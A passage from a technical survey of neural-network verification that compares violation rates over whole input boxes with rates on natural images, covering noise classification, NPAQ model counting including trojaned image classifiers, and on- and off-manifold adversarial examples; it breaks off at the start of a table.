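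ImageNet gives a similar result to CIFAR-10. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, *Practical Full Resolution Learned Lossless Image Compression* (2018) lists 6.42 bits for PNG, 5.28 for WebP, 5.08 for FLIF and 3.83 for PixelCNN, an early neural model. These small pictures are harder to compress than CIFAR-10, but larger versions are easier. At 128 by 128 pixels, where *d* is 49,152, W-PCDM averages 2.64 bits, so at least half of the images lie in less than $10^{-40{,}245}$ of their box.

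These bounds do not limit the share of a local box that natural images occupy. With ε = 0.05, every side of the local box is at most 0.1 long, so the local box fills at most $10^{-3072}$ of the whole box. That is smaller than the bounds above for CIFAR-10, so the counting argument is consistent with every image in the local box being natural.

### Why volume and data can disagree completely

If natural images fill so little of the box, the violation fraction and the data violation rate can take almost any pair of values. A box with two inputs shows this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and suppose they are always equal in real data. The box is the unit square, and the data manifold is its diagonal, along which we assume the data are spread evenly.

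If a network violates its property wherever $|x_1-x_2|>0.2$, the violating region consists of two triangles that would fit together into a square with sides of 0.8, so the violation fraction is 0.64. No data lie there, so the data violation rate is 0. If a second network violates the property wherever $|x_1-x_2|<0.01$ and $x_1>0.5$, the violating region has an area of about 0.01 but contains half of the data. The first network's violation fraction is about 64 times the second's, even though only the second network violates the property on any data.

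A network with two hidden units can output $0.2 - |x_1-x_2|$, because $|x_1-x_2|$ equals ReLU$(x_1-x_2)$ + ReLU$(x_2-x_1)$. If the property forbids negative outputs, this network violates it in exactly the two triangles. A network whose violations form the sliver needs a few more units.

The same construction works for other values. Adding violating regions away from the diagonal, where there is no data, increases only the violation fraction. To raise the data violation rate while adding almost no area, one can surround a stretch of the diagonal with a very thin violating strip. The exception is a violation fraction of exactly 0, which for a continuous network means there are no violations anywhere in the box, on the data or off it. If such a network outputs a negative number at one point, it also does so in a small region around that point, and that region has volume.

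Giving the data some thickness helps in two dimensions. Suppose the data spread evenly over the band $|x_1-x_2|<0.05$, which covers 9.75% of the square. Their density is then about 10.3 times the uniform density, so no region can contain more than 10.3 times its own area in data. A violation fraction of 1% would limit the data violation rate to about 10%. In general, if the data density never exceeds *M* times the uniform density, then

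$$\text{data violation rate}\le M\times\text{violation fraction}.$$

This limit is useless for CIFAR-10. At least half of the images lie in less than $10^{-3051}$ of the box, so *M* is at least $0.5\times10^{3051}$. The violation fraction would have to be below about $2\times10^{-3051}$ for the inequality to constrain the network's behaviour on photographs. By comparison, the bounds that CountingProVe computed for an aircraft network were a few per cent.

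So no measurable positive violation fraction in the whole image box implies anything about photographs without a further assumption about the data or the network. This logical result rests on networks designed to make the violation fraction in the box differ from the fraction on photographs. Training is not designed to produce such a difference, so the two fractions might still rise and fall together across real networks. Only experiments on trained networks can establish whether they do.

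### The choice of units

The violation fraction also depends on what the coordinates measure. An image file does not store the amount of light that reached each pixel. It stores a code value *v*, which is related to the light intensity *I* roughly by

$$I=v^{2.2},$$

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent, called gamma, gives dark tones a larger share of the 256 levels. If code values are uniform, a pixel value falls below one half with probability 0.5. If light intensity is uniform, the same event requires an intensity below $0.5^{2.2}$, which has a probability of about 0.22.

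This gap grows quickly with the number of pixels. Consider a network that violates its property whenever more than 36% of an image's 3,072 values are below one half. With uniform code values, the expected share is about 50%, and with so many independent values the actual share is almost always close to that. The violation fraction is therefore within $10^{-50}$ of 1. With uniform light intensity, the expected share is only about 22%, and the violation fraction is less than $10^{-50}$. Changing the units leaves the network, the violating images and the photographs the same, so the data violation rate does not change.

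Scaling or shifting every coordinate by a constant has no such effect, so the usual rescaling of pixel values before training is harmless. Only a nonlinear relation like gamma has this effect, and it can also arise outside images. For example, another aircraft is in the inner half of the range with probability 0.5 if its distance is uniform, but 0.25 if its position on the map is uniform, because the inner half of the range covers only a quarter of the area.

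Natural images occupy a tiny share of the input box whether pixels are measured in code values or light intensity. Switching from code values to light intensity stretches each side of a small cube by a factor of at most 2.2, so the volume of any set grows by a factor of at most $2.2^{3072}$, or about $10^{1052}$. For CIFAR-10 images that compress to 5 bits per dimension, the upper bound on the share rises from $10^{-2774}$ to $10^{-1722}$.

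In a local box, light is nearly a linear function of code value, so the choice of units matters less. For a plain mid-grey image with ε = 0.05, a pixel value falls below its original level with probability 0.50 under uniform code values and 0.47 under uniform light. But this small gap adds up over 3,072 values. The probability that more than 48.5% of them are darker than before is about 95% under uniform code values and 5% under uniform light.

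## What uniform sampling of the box tests

A uniform draw from the whole box sets each pixel value independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. An image the size of those in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such values. Two draws differ in every detail but agree closely in any average over the picture. The average brightness, for example, has a standard deviation of only 0.005 around 0.5, so no draw is noticeably darker or lighter than another.

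Distances behave the same way. The squared difference between two random values averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two draws averages *d*/6 = 512, with a standard deviation of about 11. Almost every pair of draws is therefore about 22.6 apart, and every draw is about 16 from the plain grey image at the centre of the box. Estimating a violation fraction from 10,000 draws therefore means testing a network on 10,000 similar images that all look like static.

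### Why the fraction tends towards 0 or 1

A network's margin on a property is a number that is positive at inputs where the network satisfies the property and negative at inputs where it violates it. If the property requires a certain class, the margin could be that class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Each random value raises or lowers it slightly, and with thousands of independent values, most of these changes cancel. If *L* is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, the margin's standard deviation is $L/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29*L*, whatever the number of pixels. Moving 22.6 units along the weight vector would change the margin by 22.6*L*, but the difference between two random draws almost never points in that direction.

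Real networks are not weighted sums, but a similar result holds for any margin that is *L*-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance *r* changes the margin by at most *Lr*. The proof converts uniform noise into Gaussian noise, using a map that *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) sets out with exact constants. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *z* is a standard normal number, Φ(*z*) is uniform between 0 and 1, so applying Φ to 3,072 normal numbers gives a uniform draw from the box. The slope of Φ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. As a function of the normal numbers, the margin is therefore Lipschitz with the smaller constant $K=L/\sqrt{2\pi}$. A standard inequality limits the probability that such a function strays from its mean by more than *t* to $2\exp(-t^2/2K^2)$. Substituting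 *K* gives

$$P\bigl(|\text{margin}-\text{mean margin}|>t\bigr)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi t^2}{L^2}\right).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the mean margin is 2*L*, the violation fraction is at most $2e^{-4\pi}$, or about 0.000007. If the mean margin is −2*L*, the fraction is at least 1 minus that amount. A fraction between 1% and 99% requires a mean margin within about 1.3*L* of zero. For example, a network that checks whether the average brightness exceeds 0.5 divides the box exactly in half, which requires a mean margin of zero.

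*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains the geometry behind the inequality. When a region fills less than half of the box, most of its points are so close to its edge that a tiny mean squared change can push them out. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for how much of the box lies within a given distance of a region. If 1% of the box violates a property, at least 99.6% of the box lies within a distance of 2 from a violation. Over 3,072 values, this distance is a typical change of 0.036 per value, or about nine of the 256 brightness levels. A small violation fraction therefore doesn't mean that violations are far from a typical point.

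Shafahi and colleagues use this to prove that most inputs have adversarial examples nearby, provided that the data are not too concentrated in the box. The theorem works well for uniform noise, but photographs are too concentrated for it to be useful. CIFAR-10 is concentrated in so little of the box that the theorem guarantees nothing until the permitted change reaches a length of about 47, and the box's longest diagonal is only 55.

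Large Lipschitz constants are the main reason to be careful with the inequality itself. If a change of length 0.5 somewhere in the box takes the margin from 10 to 0, then *L* is at least 20, and the bound on the probability of straying by 10 or more is at least 0.91, which is nearly useless. Shafahi and colleagues cite a finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that even untrained networks with random weights have large Lipschitz constants in high dimensions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) treats a small constant, around 1, as the mark of a robust network, so the guarantee is strongest for networks that ordinary ones do not resemble.

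However, *L* is the steepest slope anywhere, and a network can be steep near photographs but fairly flat across noise. The related Poincaré inequality limits the margin's variance to the mean squared slope over the box divided by $\pi^2$. The slope on noise therefore limits the spread, and it is easier to measure by running the network on noise.

### The classes that networks give to noise

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each dataset. They gave 100 noise images to four CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 to four ImageNet networks.

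| Network | Trained on | Classes given to noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet40 | CIFAR-10 | cat 100% |
| PyramidNet110 | CIFAR-10 | cat 95%, bird 5% |
| DiaResNet164 | CIFAR-10 | cat 77%, bird 23% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | bird 100% |
| BN-Inception | ImageNet | chain mail 99.3% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | doormat 98.9% |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | prayer rug 93.6%, chain mail 6.0% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | window screen 78.8%, jean 13.7%, tennis ball 3.8% |

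Gaussian noise differs slightly from uniform noise, but both look like static of similar contrast. Six of the eight networks put more than 90% of the Gaussian noise in one class, as expected if margins between classes barely vary across noise. The other two do not, so the pattern doesn't hold for every network.

Other experiments gave similar results. In *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020), a ten-class network labelled nearly all random noise as "bird", and so did retrained copies with new starting weights and networks of other designs. A cat-versus-dog network labelled all of it "cat". *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) used more varied noise, built from wave patterns fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNet152 assigned a million of these images to only about half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and some other networks used fewer, although the images were also much smaller than the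 networks' training images.

Menn and colleagues suspect that networks have a default class for pictures without identifiable features. Cats and birds appear in many postures in CIFAR-10, and chain mail, rugs and window screens consist of simple repeated shapes. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the default class largely determines the violation fraction of any property about classes. If a property forbids "doormat", the fraction is probably close to 1 for VGG16 and close to 0 for DenseNet121, which gave that label to none of the 1,000 noise images.

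The same problem affects comparisons between networks, such as the requirement that a compressed copy agree with the original. DenseNet40 and ResNet56 disagreed on every noise image, so a comparison over noise would show no agreement between them. Yet networks of these kinds usually classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10's photographs correctly, and any two that do must agree on at least 80% of them.

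### Confidence on noise

A classifier usually converts its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of them is its confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks give high confidence even to static, if it is far enough from the training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing score exceeds the others by an ever larger margin and the confidence approaches 1.

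The theorem does not cover images because the box is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence inside it. Half of their noise images were photographs with the pixels shuffled, and half were uniform draws. They blurred both kinds and stretched the contrast back to the full range, which produces soft blotches that a raw uniform draw almost never contains. The table lists average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

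| Collection | Test images | Noise | Noise, after training on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from networks that were also trained on noise images and penalized for high confidence on them. Their confidence on noise fell to chance level, 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% with and without this training. The two networks would therefore have very different violation fractions for a property that forbids high confidence on noise, even though they classify photographs equally well.

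Random draws also missed a great deal. When Hein and colleagues searched around each noise image, changing every pixel value by up to 0.3, they found inputs on which the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.985. A further method, which trains against such searches, brought this down to 0.112. (Guarantees of low confidence on noise are a separate matter from these measurements.)

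The evidence is thinner for raw uniform noise. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform draws by a growing factor until the ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor for CIFAR-10 was 8.1, so at least half of the unscaled draws stayed below that level. When they clipped the scaled images to the permitted range, 99.9% of them still had a confidence above 95%. But a uniform draw multiplied by eight and then clipped is about seven-eighths pure white, and uniform sampling would never produce it. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), the top class for random noise in the ImageNet network Inception-v4 was "kite", with an average probability of only 0.08. That is far above the 0.001 each class would get from an even spread, but it is low enough to show that a network can choose the same class every time without being confident in it.

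*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often each output value occurs over all possible images. The networks it studies tell handwritten 0s from 1s with a single output, negative for 0 and positive for 1. Plain sampling would find only the most common values, so the paper's sampler records the outputs it has visited, favours rare ones, and uses the network's gradients to find inputs that produce them. On images of 5 by 5 black or white pixels, the estimate matched a count of all $2^{25}$ inputs. The outputs for these images spread over almost the whole possible range, because 25 pixels are too few for their effects to cancel much.

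At the normal size of 28 by 28 pixels, a simple convolutional network gave the vast majority of images a value near −55, while its test images fell between −20 and 12. The network therefore classified static as a 0 more strongly than any real 0 in the test set. A version of the sampler that changed pixels at random ran for 60 million steps over about ten days and reached only outputs between −55 and −53. Liu and colleagues also inspected hundreds of images whose outputs matched those of real digits and found no recognisable digits among them.

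The exact proportions are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that some outputs are rarer than the common ones by a factor of $e^{5500}$, which exceeds the number of possible images, $256^{784}$ or about $e^{4347}$. They also have no proof that the sampler converges. The position of the peak does not depend on those extreme ratios.

### Counting over every black-and-white image

All these experiments rely on sampling. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues instead count over the full set of possible inputs, with a provable error limit. Their tool, NPAQ, works on binarised networks, where every weight is +1 or −1 and every unit outputs one of two values. For images, they reduced the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, which leaves $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

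In such a network, each unit's output depends on whether enough of its inputs match its weights. NPAQ writes these checks and the property as one logical formula. The formula also contains helper variables, so the tool counts only distinct inputs. A counter then adds random parity conditions, such as "an even number of these pixels are white". Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough remain, the counter lists them and doubles their number once for each condition added.

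As Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey of counting methods, the guarantee for such counters has two parameters, a tolerance ε (unrelated to the radius of a local box) and an allowed failure probability δ. Baluta and colleagues chose ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the reported count has at least an 80% chance of being between 1/1.8 and 1.8 times the true count. The actual errors seem smaller, since tightening ε to 0.1 in three test cases changed the counts by at most about 10%.

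Their most telling application concerns trojan attacks, in which someone trains a network to assign every image containing a small pattern, the trigger, to a chosen target class. The trigger fixes 4 of the 100 pixels, so $2^{96}$ images contain it. Baluta and colleagues trained each of four network designs for five target classes and saved snapshots after 1, 10 and 30 passes through the training data. For each snapshot, they compared the share of all $2^{96}$ images that the network assigned to the target class with the share of test digits that it assigned to that class once the trigger was added.

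| Hidden units per layer | Target digit | Epoch | Share of all $2^{96}$ images | Share of test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 70.31% | 74.20% |
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 12.11% | 61.85% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 0.19% | 77.70% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 4 | 30 | 0.82% | 82.47% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 25.39% | 11.96% |

The tolerance is too small to explain the gaps. A reported 0.19% means a value between 0.11% and 0.34%, and a reported 25.39% means one between 14% and 46%. Between epochs 10 and 30, the attack on the digit 9 became more successful on test images while its share of the box fell by a factor of more than 60. Anyone looking only at the count would conclude that the attack had almost disappeared, though it worked on more than three-quarters of real digits.

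Few of these shares are close to 0 or 1. That fits the earlier argument, because the images have only a hundred pixels and flipping one can completely switch a binarised unit, so the margin has no small Lipschitz constant. It also means that random sampling can estimate many of the shares, and counting is needed only when a share is too small to sample. Among 100,000 random images with the trigger, a share of 0.19% would produce about 190 hits, give or take 14, which is a better estimate than the guarantee provides.

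The counts also combine the trigger's effect with the network's existing preference for a class. If a network already classifies most static as "1", it will probably classify most static with a trigger as "1" too, even if the trigger has no effect. A fair measure of the attack over the box would subtract the share of images classified as "1" without the trigger.

Baluta and colleagues used each measure to pick which of three snapshots had the most effective trojan, and the two picks matched in 10 of 20 cases. Five of the 60 counts ran out of time, and in one of the ten matches only one snapshot had a finished count, so it was picked by default. Picking at random among the snapshots with finished counts would have matched in about eight cases. Some of the picked snapshots also led by less than the tolerance, such as 27.73% over 25.78%.

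The difficulty also arises outside images. NPAQ counted how often changing only a person's recorded gender, race or marital status changes the income predicted from census records with 66 yes-or-no features. On average, the prediction changed for about 19% of all possible inputs. The count gives the same weight to every combination of age, education, occupation and country, including combinations that no one has, yet Baluta and colleagues describe such figures as percentages of individuals. They acknowledge that counting assumes a uniform distribution and leave weighted counting to future work.

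### What a local box samples instead

A local box is built around a photograph, so uniform samples from it avoid the worst of these problems. Changing each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels, adds a faint grain but doesn't change the correct class, so any other classification is an error in the ordinary sense.

The grain itself is nearly all off-manifold. A uniform change between −*r* and *r* has a variance of $r^2/3$, which is about 0.00033 for *r* = 8/255. Adding this up over 3,072 values gives a squared length of about 1.01, so the noise has a length of about 1.0, and the spread around that is tiny. Because the values are independent and equally variable, the noise has the same variance in every direction, including the tangent directions of the data manifold. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, the squared length along the manifold is

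$$20\times\frac{(8/255)^2}{3}\approx 0.0066,$$

which corresponds to a length of about 0.08. Only 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of the squared length lies along the manifold, and the remaining 99.35% lies in normal directions. With the highest estimate, 96, the share along the manifold would still be only about 3%. The calculation treats the surface as flat over this distance. It fails for heavily textured pictures such as gravel, whose surroundings are nearly full-dimensional.

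A local box also leaves out most natural changes to its photograph, though it includes a great many unnatural ones. In the toy world of red discs on white walls, moving the disc sideways by one pixel turns some edge pixels from white to red, which changes two of their three values by 1. A limit of 8/255 on each value lets the disc move only about a thirtieth of a pixel.

*PixelDefend* (2017) confirms this departure from the data with a model that assigns a probability to every image. Of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images, 175 needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension under the model. After random noise of up to eight levels was added to each pixel value, 9,874 did. The accuracy of a standard network fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. If a violation means any answer other than the true class, the 12.7% error rate on noisy images estimates the average violation fraction over the local boxes, because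 the test drew one random point from the box around each image. The network already got 8.0% wrong without noise, so the noise added only 4.7 percentage points.

When Menn and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value of 200 ImageNet photographs by 0.02 at random, the accuracy of each of the four networks they tested stayed the same, at 81.8% on average. When they instead chose whether to raise or lower each value so as to mislead the networks, using perturbations averaged over 270 other networks, accuracy fell to 13.2%. Both changes have the same length. Random noise spreads that length over all directions, so it typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest harmful change before it causes an error, as *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives.

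NPAQ uses a black-and-white version of the local box. Baluta and colleagues took 30 test digits, each a picture of 100 pixels, and counted how many of the images that differ from each digit in a few pixels receive a different class. Flipping up to two pixels gives 5,051 images around each digit, and the average share with a changed class ranged from 10% to 16% across the four network designs. Flipping exactly five gives about 75 million, and the share ranged from 22% to 39%. These shares are much higher than in the photograph experiments because flipping one pixel out of 100 changes a picture drastically. Five random flips usually leave a digit readable, though a few well-placed ones could turn a 1 into a 7.

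Baluta and colleagues note that the largest design had the best accuracy, at 88%, but also the most misclassified neighbours with five flips. The second result is shaky because 17 of the design's 30 counts timed out, and the average covers only the 13 that finished. With up to two flips, where every count finished, a smaller design had more misclassified neighbours.

They also counted after adversarial training, which adds misleading images to the training data. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the plain network had fewer misclassified neighbours within two flips than the adversarially trained one. Most of the differences are smaller than a factor of 1.8, so the formal guarantee cannot establish which network has fewer, though a computer could check all 5,051 images within two flips. Even if the plain network does have fewer, adversarial training may still have served its purpose, because it targets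 the changes that an attack would choose, and the count gives those few changes no more weight than any of the thousands of random ones.

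## Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Adding random noise of up to eight brightness levels per pixel takes a photograph off the manifold but rarely changes a network's answer. An attack limited to changes of the same size usually does change it. The errors an attack finds add to the data violation rate only if they are on the manifold, because only then could a camera produce the images that cause them.

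### Two attacks and three ways to find the manifold

A pixel-space attack searches for errors by changing pixels freely. Most of the experiments below use projected gradient descent (PGD) for this. It calculates how the network's loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, depends on each pixel value, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted set of images, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted image. Then it repeats the process. For an image *x* of class *y*, the aim is

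$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{loss}\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

A latent-space attack applies the same procedure to the inputs of a generator *G*. If the latent numbers *z* produce the image *x*, the aim is

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \text{loss}\bigl(f(G(z+\zeta)),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{with } |\zeta_j|\le\eta\text{ for every latent number } j.$$

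The generator can produce every image this search visits, so the result is on-manifold if the generator describes the manifold correctly. A small change to one latent number can greatly change many pixel values, so setting ε equal to η does not make the two attacks equally strong.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, described the manifold in three ways. For the FONTS dataset, they built a generator that takes the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them at random. Six numbers describe the transformation, so each letter in each typeface has a six-dimensional manifold in the 784-dimensional input box. To measure an altered image's distance from this manifold, a program adjusts the six numbers until the generated letter is as close to the image as possible, then takes the distance that remains.

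Nobody has an exact generator for handwritten digits. There, Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of the altered image and computed how each differs from the original image. They treated every combination of these differences as a tangent direction. If the columns of a matrix *X* hold the differences and δ is the attack's change, then

$$\text{distance from the manifold}=\min_{\beta}\ \lVert \delta-X\beta\rVert .$$

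This replaces a curved surface with a flat patch of up to 50 dimensions, at least twice the estimates for handwritten digits. A patch with too many dimensions tends to make a change look more on-manifold than it is, so this approximation should not exaggerate how far attacks leave the manifold.

The third description is a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, in which an encoder compresses an image to a few latent numbers (ten in their experiments) and a decoder turns them back into an image. Another network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training the decoder against this network makes its images more realistic.

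### Keeping the true label

A latent-space attack can go too far and turn a 5 into a proper 6. A network that then answers "6" is right. Stutz and colleagues therefore call an altered version $\tilde x$ of an image of class *y* an on-manifold adversarial example only if

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other class } y'.$$

Here $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability, under the true data distribution, that the image $\tilde x$ belongs to class *y*. The network has to misclassify $\tilde x$ while the original class is still the most probable one.

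These probabilities are unknown for real digits, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a separate generator for each class. An attack on a 5 could then reach only images that the generator of 5s produces. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* reports that when they used one generator for all classes, some attacked digits turned into other digits, even with the latent limit reduced from 0.3 to 0.1. Separate generators make this less likely but don't rule it out, since a generator of 5s may occasionally produce an image that most people would read as a 6.

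The definition does not apply to images with zero probability under the data distribution, because $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ is undefined for them. A strictly off-manifold image therefore has no true class in this sense. Pixel-space attacks rely instead on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the class unchanged.

### Letters, digits, clothes and faces

Besides FONTS, Stutz and colleagues used the handwritten digits of EMNIST, the small greyscale images of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and the portraits of CelebA, which the networks classified as male or female. They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each training set size. The main pixel-space attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

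On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original test image. The example's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the attack's change, which means the attack left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result was the same for EMNIST with the patch of 50 neighbours, and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for small changes.

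Random noise would also be nearly at right angles to the manifold. Only about 6/784 of the squared length of noise added to a FONTS letter, or 0.8%, would lie along it. On EMNIST the share would be at most 6.4%, so the distance from the patch would be at least 97% of the noise's length. The measurement therefore distinguishes attacks from natural changes but not from noise. It does rule out the possibility that pixel-space attacks work mainly by finding rotations or shifts that the network handles badly.

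Stutz and colleagues also offer an argument for the right angle. If a network generalises well, its loss is close to zero all along the manifold, so the direction in which the loss rises fastest has no component along the manifold. PGD follows that direction. The argument fails wherever the network makes errors on the manifold, because the loss there is not constant.

Next they compared test error with the success rate of attacks, counting only images that the network had classified correctly so that existing errors could not inflate the rate. As the training set grew, test error fell and latent-space attacks succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's pictures resembled real ones less closely. It also appeared on CelebA, although most of the attacked portraits did not look realistic. The success rate of pixel-space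 attacks barely changed, except on networks that had trained on such attacks. For simple fully connected networks it stayed near 100% whatever the test error.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that resisting on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as generalising well. In line with this, training on latent-space attacks considerably reduced test error on FONTS, especially with few training images.

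The trend is more reliable than the success rates. On EMNIST, a latent-space attack with a fixed limit on the length of the change succeeded in at most about 3% of cases. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which penalises long changes but has no fixed limit, succeeded in roughly half or more. Both rates were related to test error.

### Squiggles

Learned generators leave doubt about whether attacked images are on the manifold and keep their labels. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, removed both doubts with a synthetic task called Squiggles. Each image shows a curve on 60 by 60 grey pixels, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 latent numbers determine 100 points on the curve, and these points, with two coordinates each, determine the image, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a box of 3,600.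 A program computes the true answer for any curve, including one that an attack has changed.

A ResNet-34, a common image network, scored 98.75% on the test set after training on more than 66 million curves without repeating any. It needed that much data to reach that accuracy, since the same training gave 97.95% with two million curves and only 89.35% with about 33,000.

| Test | 60 by 60 pixels | 120 by 120 pixels |
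| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Strongest latent-space attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel-space attack of length 0.15 | 12.86% | – |
| Same attack, after training with pixel noise | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Pixel-space attack of length 0.30, after training with pixel noise | – | 88.52% |

The latent-space attack used latent changes of nine different lengths. Changes of length 0.075 did the most damage, and larger changes did less. The larger changes altered the true answer more often and sometimes made the curve easier to judge.

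The pixel-space attack had a Euclidean length of 0.15. Over 3,600 pixels, this is a typical change of 0.0025 per pixel, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels. The attack reduced accuracy to 12.86%, compared with 65% for guessing "no crossing" every time.

Because the generator is known, Kindermans and Staats could also measure how difficult each image is. They recorded the smallest change to its latent numbers that switched the true answer. About 6% of ordinary test curves were within 0.01875 of a switch, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong. Many ordinary errors were therefore on borderline curves, such as a line that just touches itself. Errors from latent-space attacks also tended to be on borderline curves, but pixel-space attacks worked on easy and difficult curves alike.

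### Training with pixel noise

If the pixel-space attack succeeds because it leaves the manifold, training on the images around the manifold should stop it. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every training pixel. This noise typically has a length of 4.8, which is 32 times that of the attack. Accuracy under the attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves.

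They conclude that off-manifold behaviour explains 92% of the successful attacks. That reading is generous, because training with noise makes a network less sensitive to small changes in any direction, so it could also have prevented errors with some other cause. Still, the ordinary network was very accurate on the manifold and failed almost completely a tiny distance away from it, and that result does not depend on the noise experiment.

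The attacks that still succeeded concentrated on meaningful places, such as the point where two lines meet, but most of their length was still off-manifold. PGD also did much more harm to the noise-trained networks than random noise of the same length did, although both were equally probable under the training noise. A network with low error on random noise could therefore still have errors that a search would find.

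Noise training also becomes harder as images grow. Images of 120 by 120 pixels have four times as many pixels as the smaller images, so a change must be twice as long to have the same size per pixel. At that length, accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% for the smaller ones. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, and note that earlier researchers gained much less from it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

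### Errors on the manifold itself

Squiggles suggests that an accurate network makes few on-manifold errors and that most of these are excusable. An older experiment, often called Adversarial Spheres, gave a very different result. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the point stays on the manifold and its true class cannot change.

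A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but the attack still found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

High-dimensional geometry makes this possible. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, the cap has to reach nearly to the equator to cover a noticeable share of the surface, and most points are then close to it. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman had proved in 1977 that no other set covering the same share of the surface is further away on average than a cap. Gilmer and colleagues derive their bound from this result. For an error rate μ in *n* dimensions, the greatest possible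 average distance is about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles their distance. On such data, a violation rate too low for sampling to detect is compatible with a violation close to almost every input.

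On-manifold errors could be avoided even here. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 weights lie between $1/1.3^2$ (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, all the weights ended up in this range. With a million training points, 325 weights were outside it, yet the network classified 20 million random test points without error. For the ReLU network, the attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

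Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether the bound could explain adversarial examples on the MNIST digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with 0.7% test error, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow errors to be much further away, so it cannot fully explain why the network's errors are so close.

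### Learned manifolds for photographs

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to photographs in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, using a generator that takes the class as an extra input to preserve the label. They trained networks on clean images, images altered by pixel-space attacks, or images altered by latent-space attacks. The table shows accuracy under PGD in pixel space and latent space.

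| Collection | Training | No attack | Pixel-space attack | Latent-space attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
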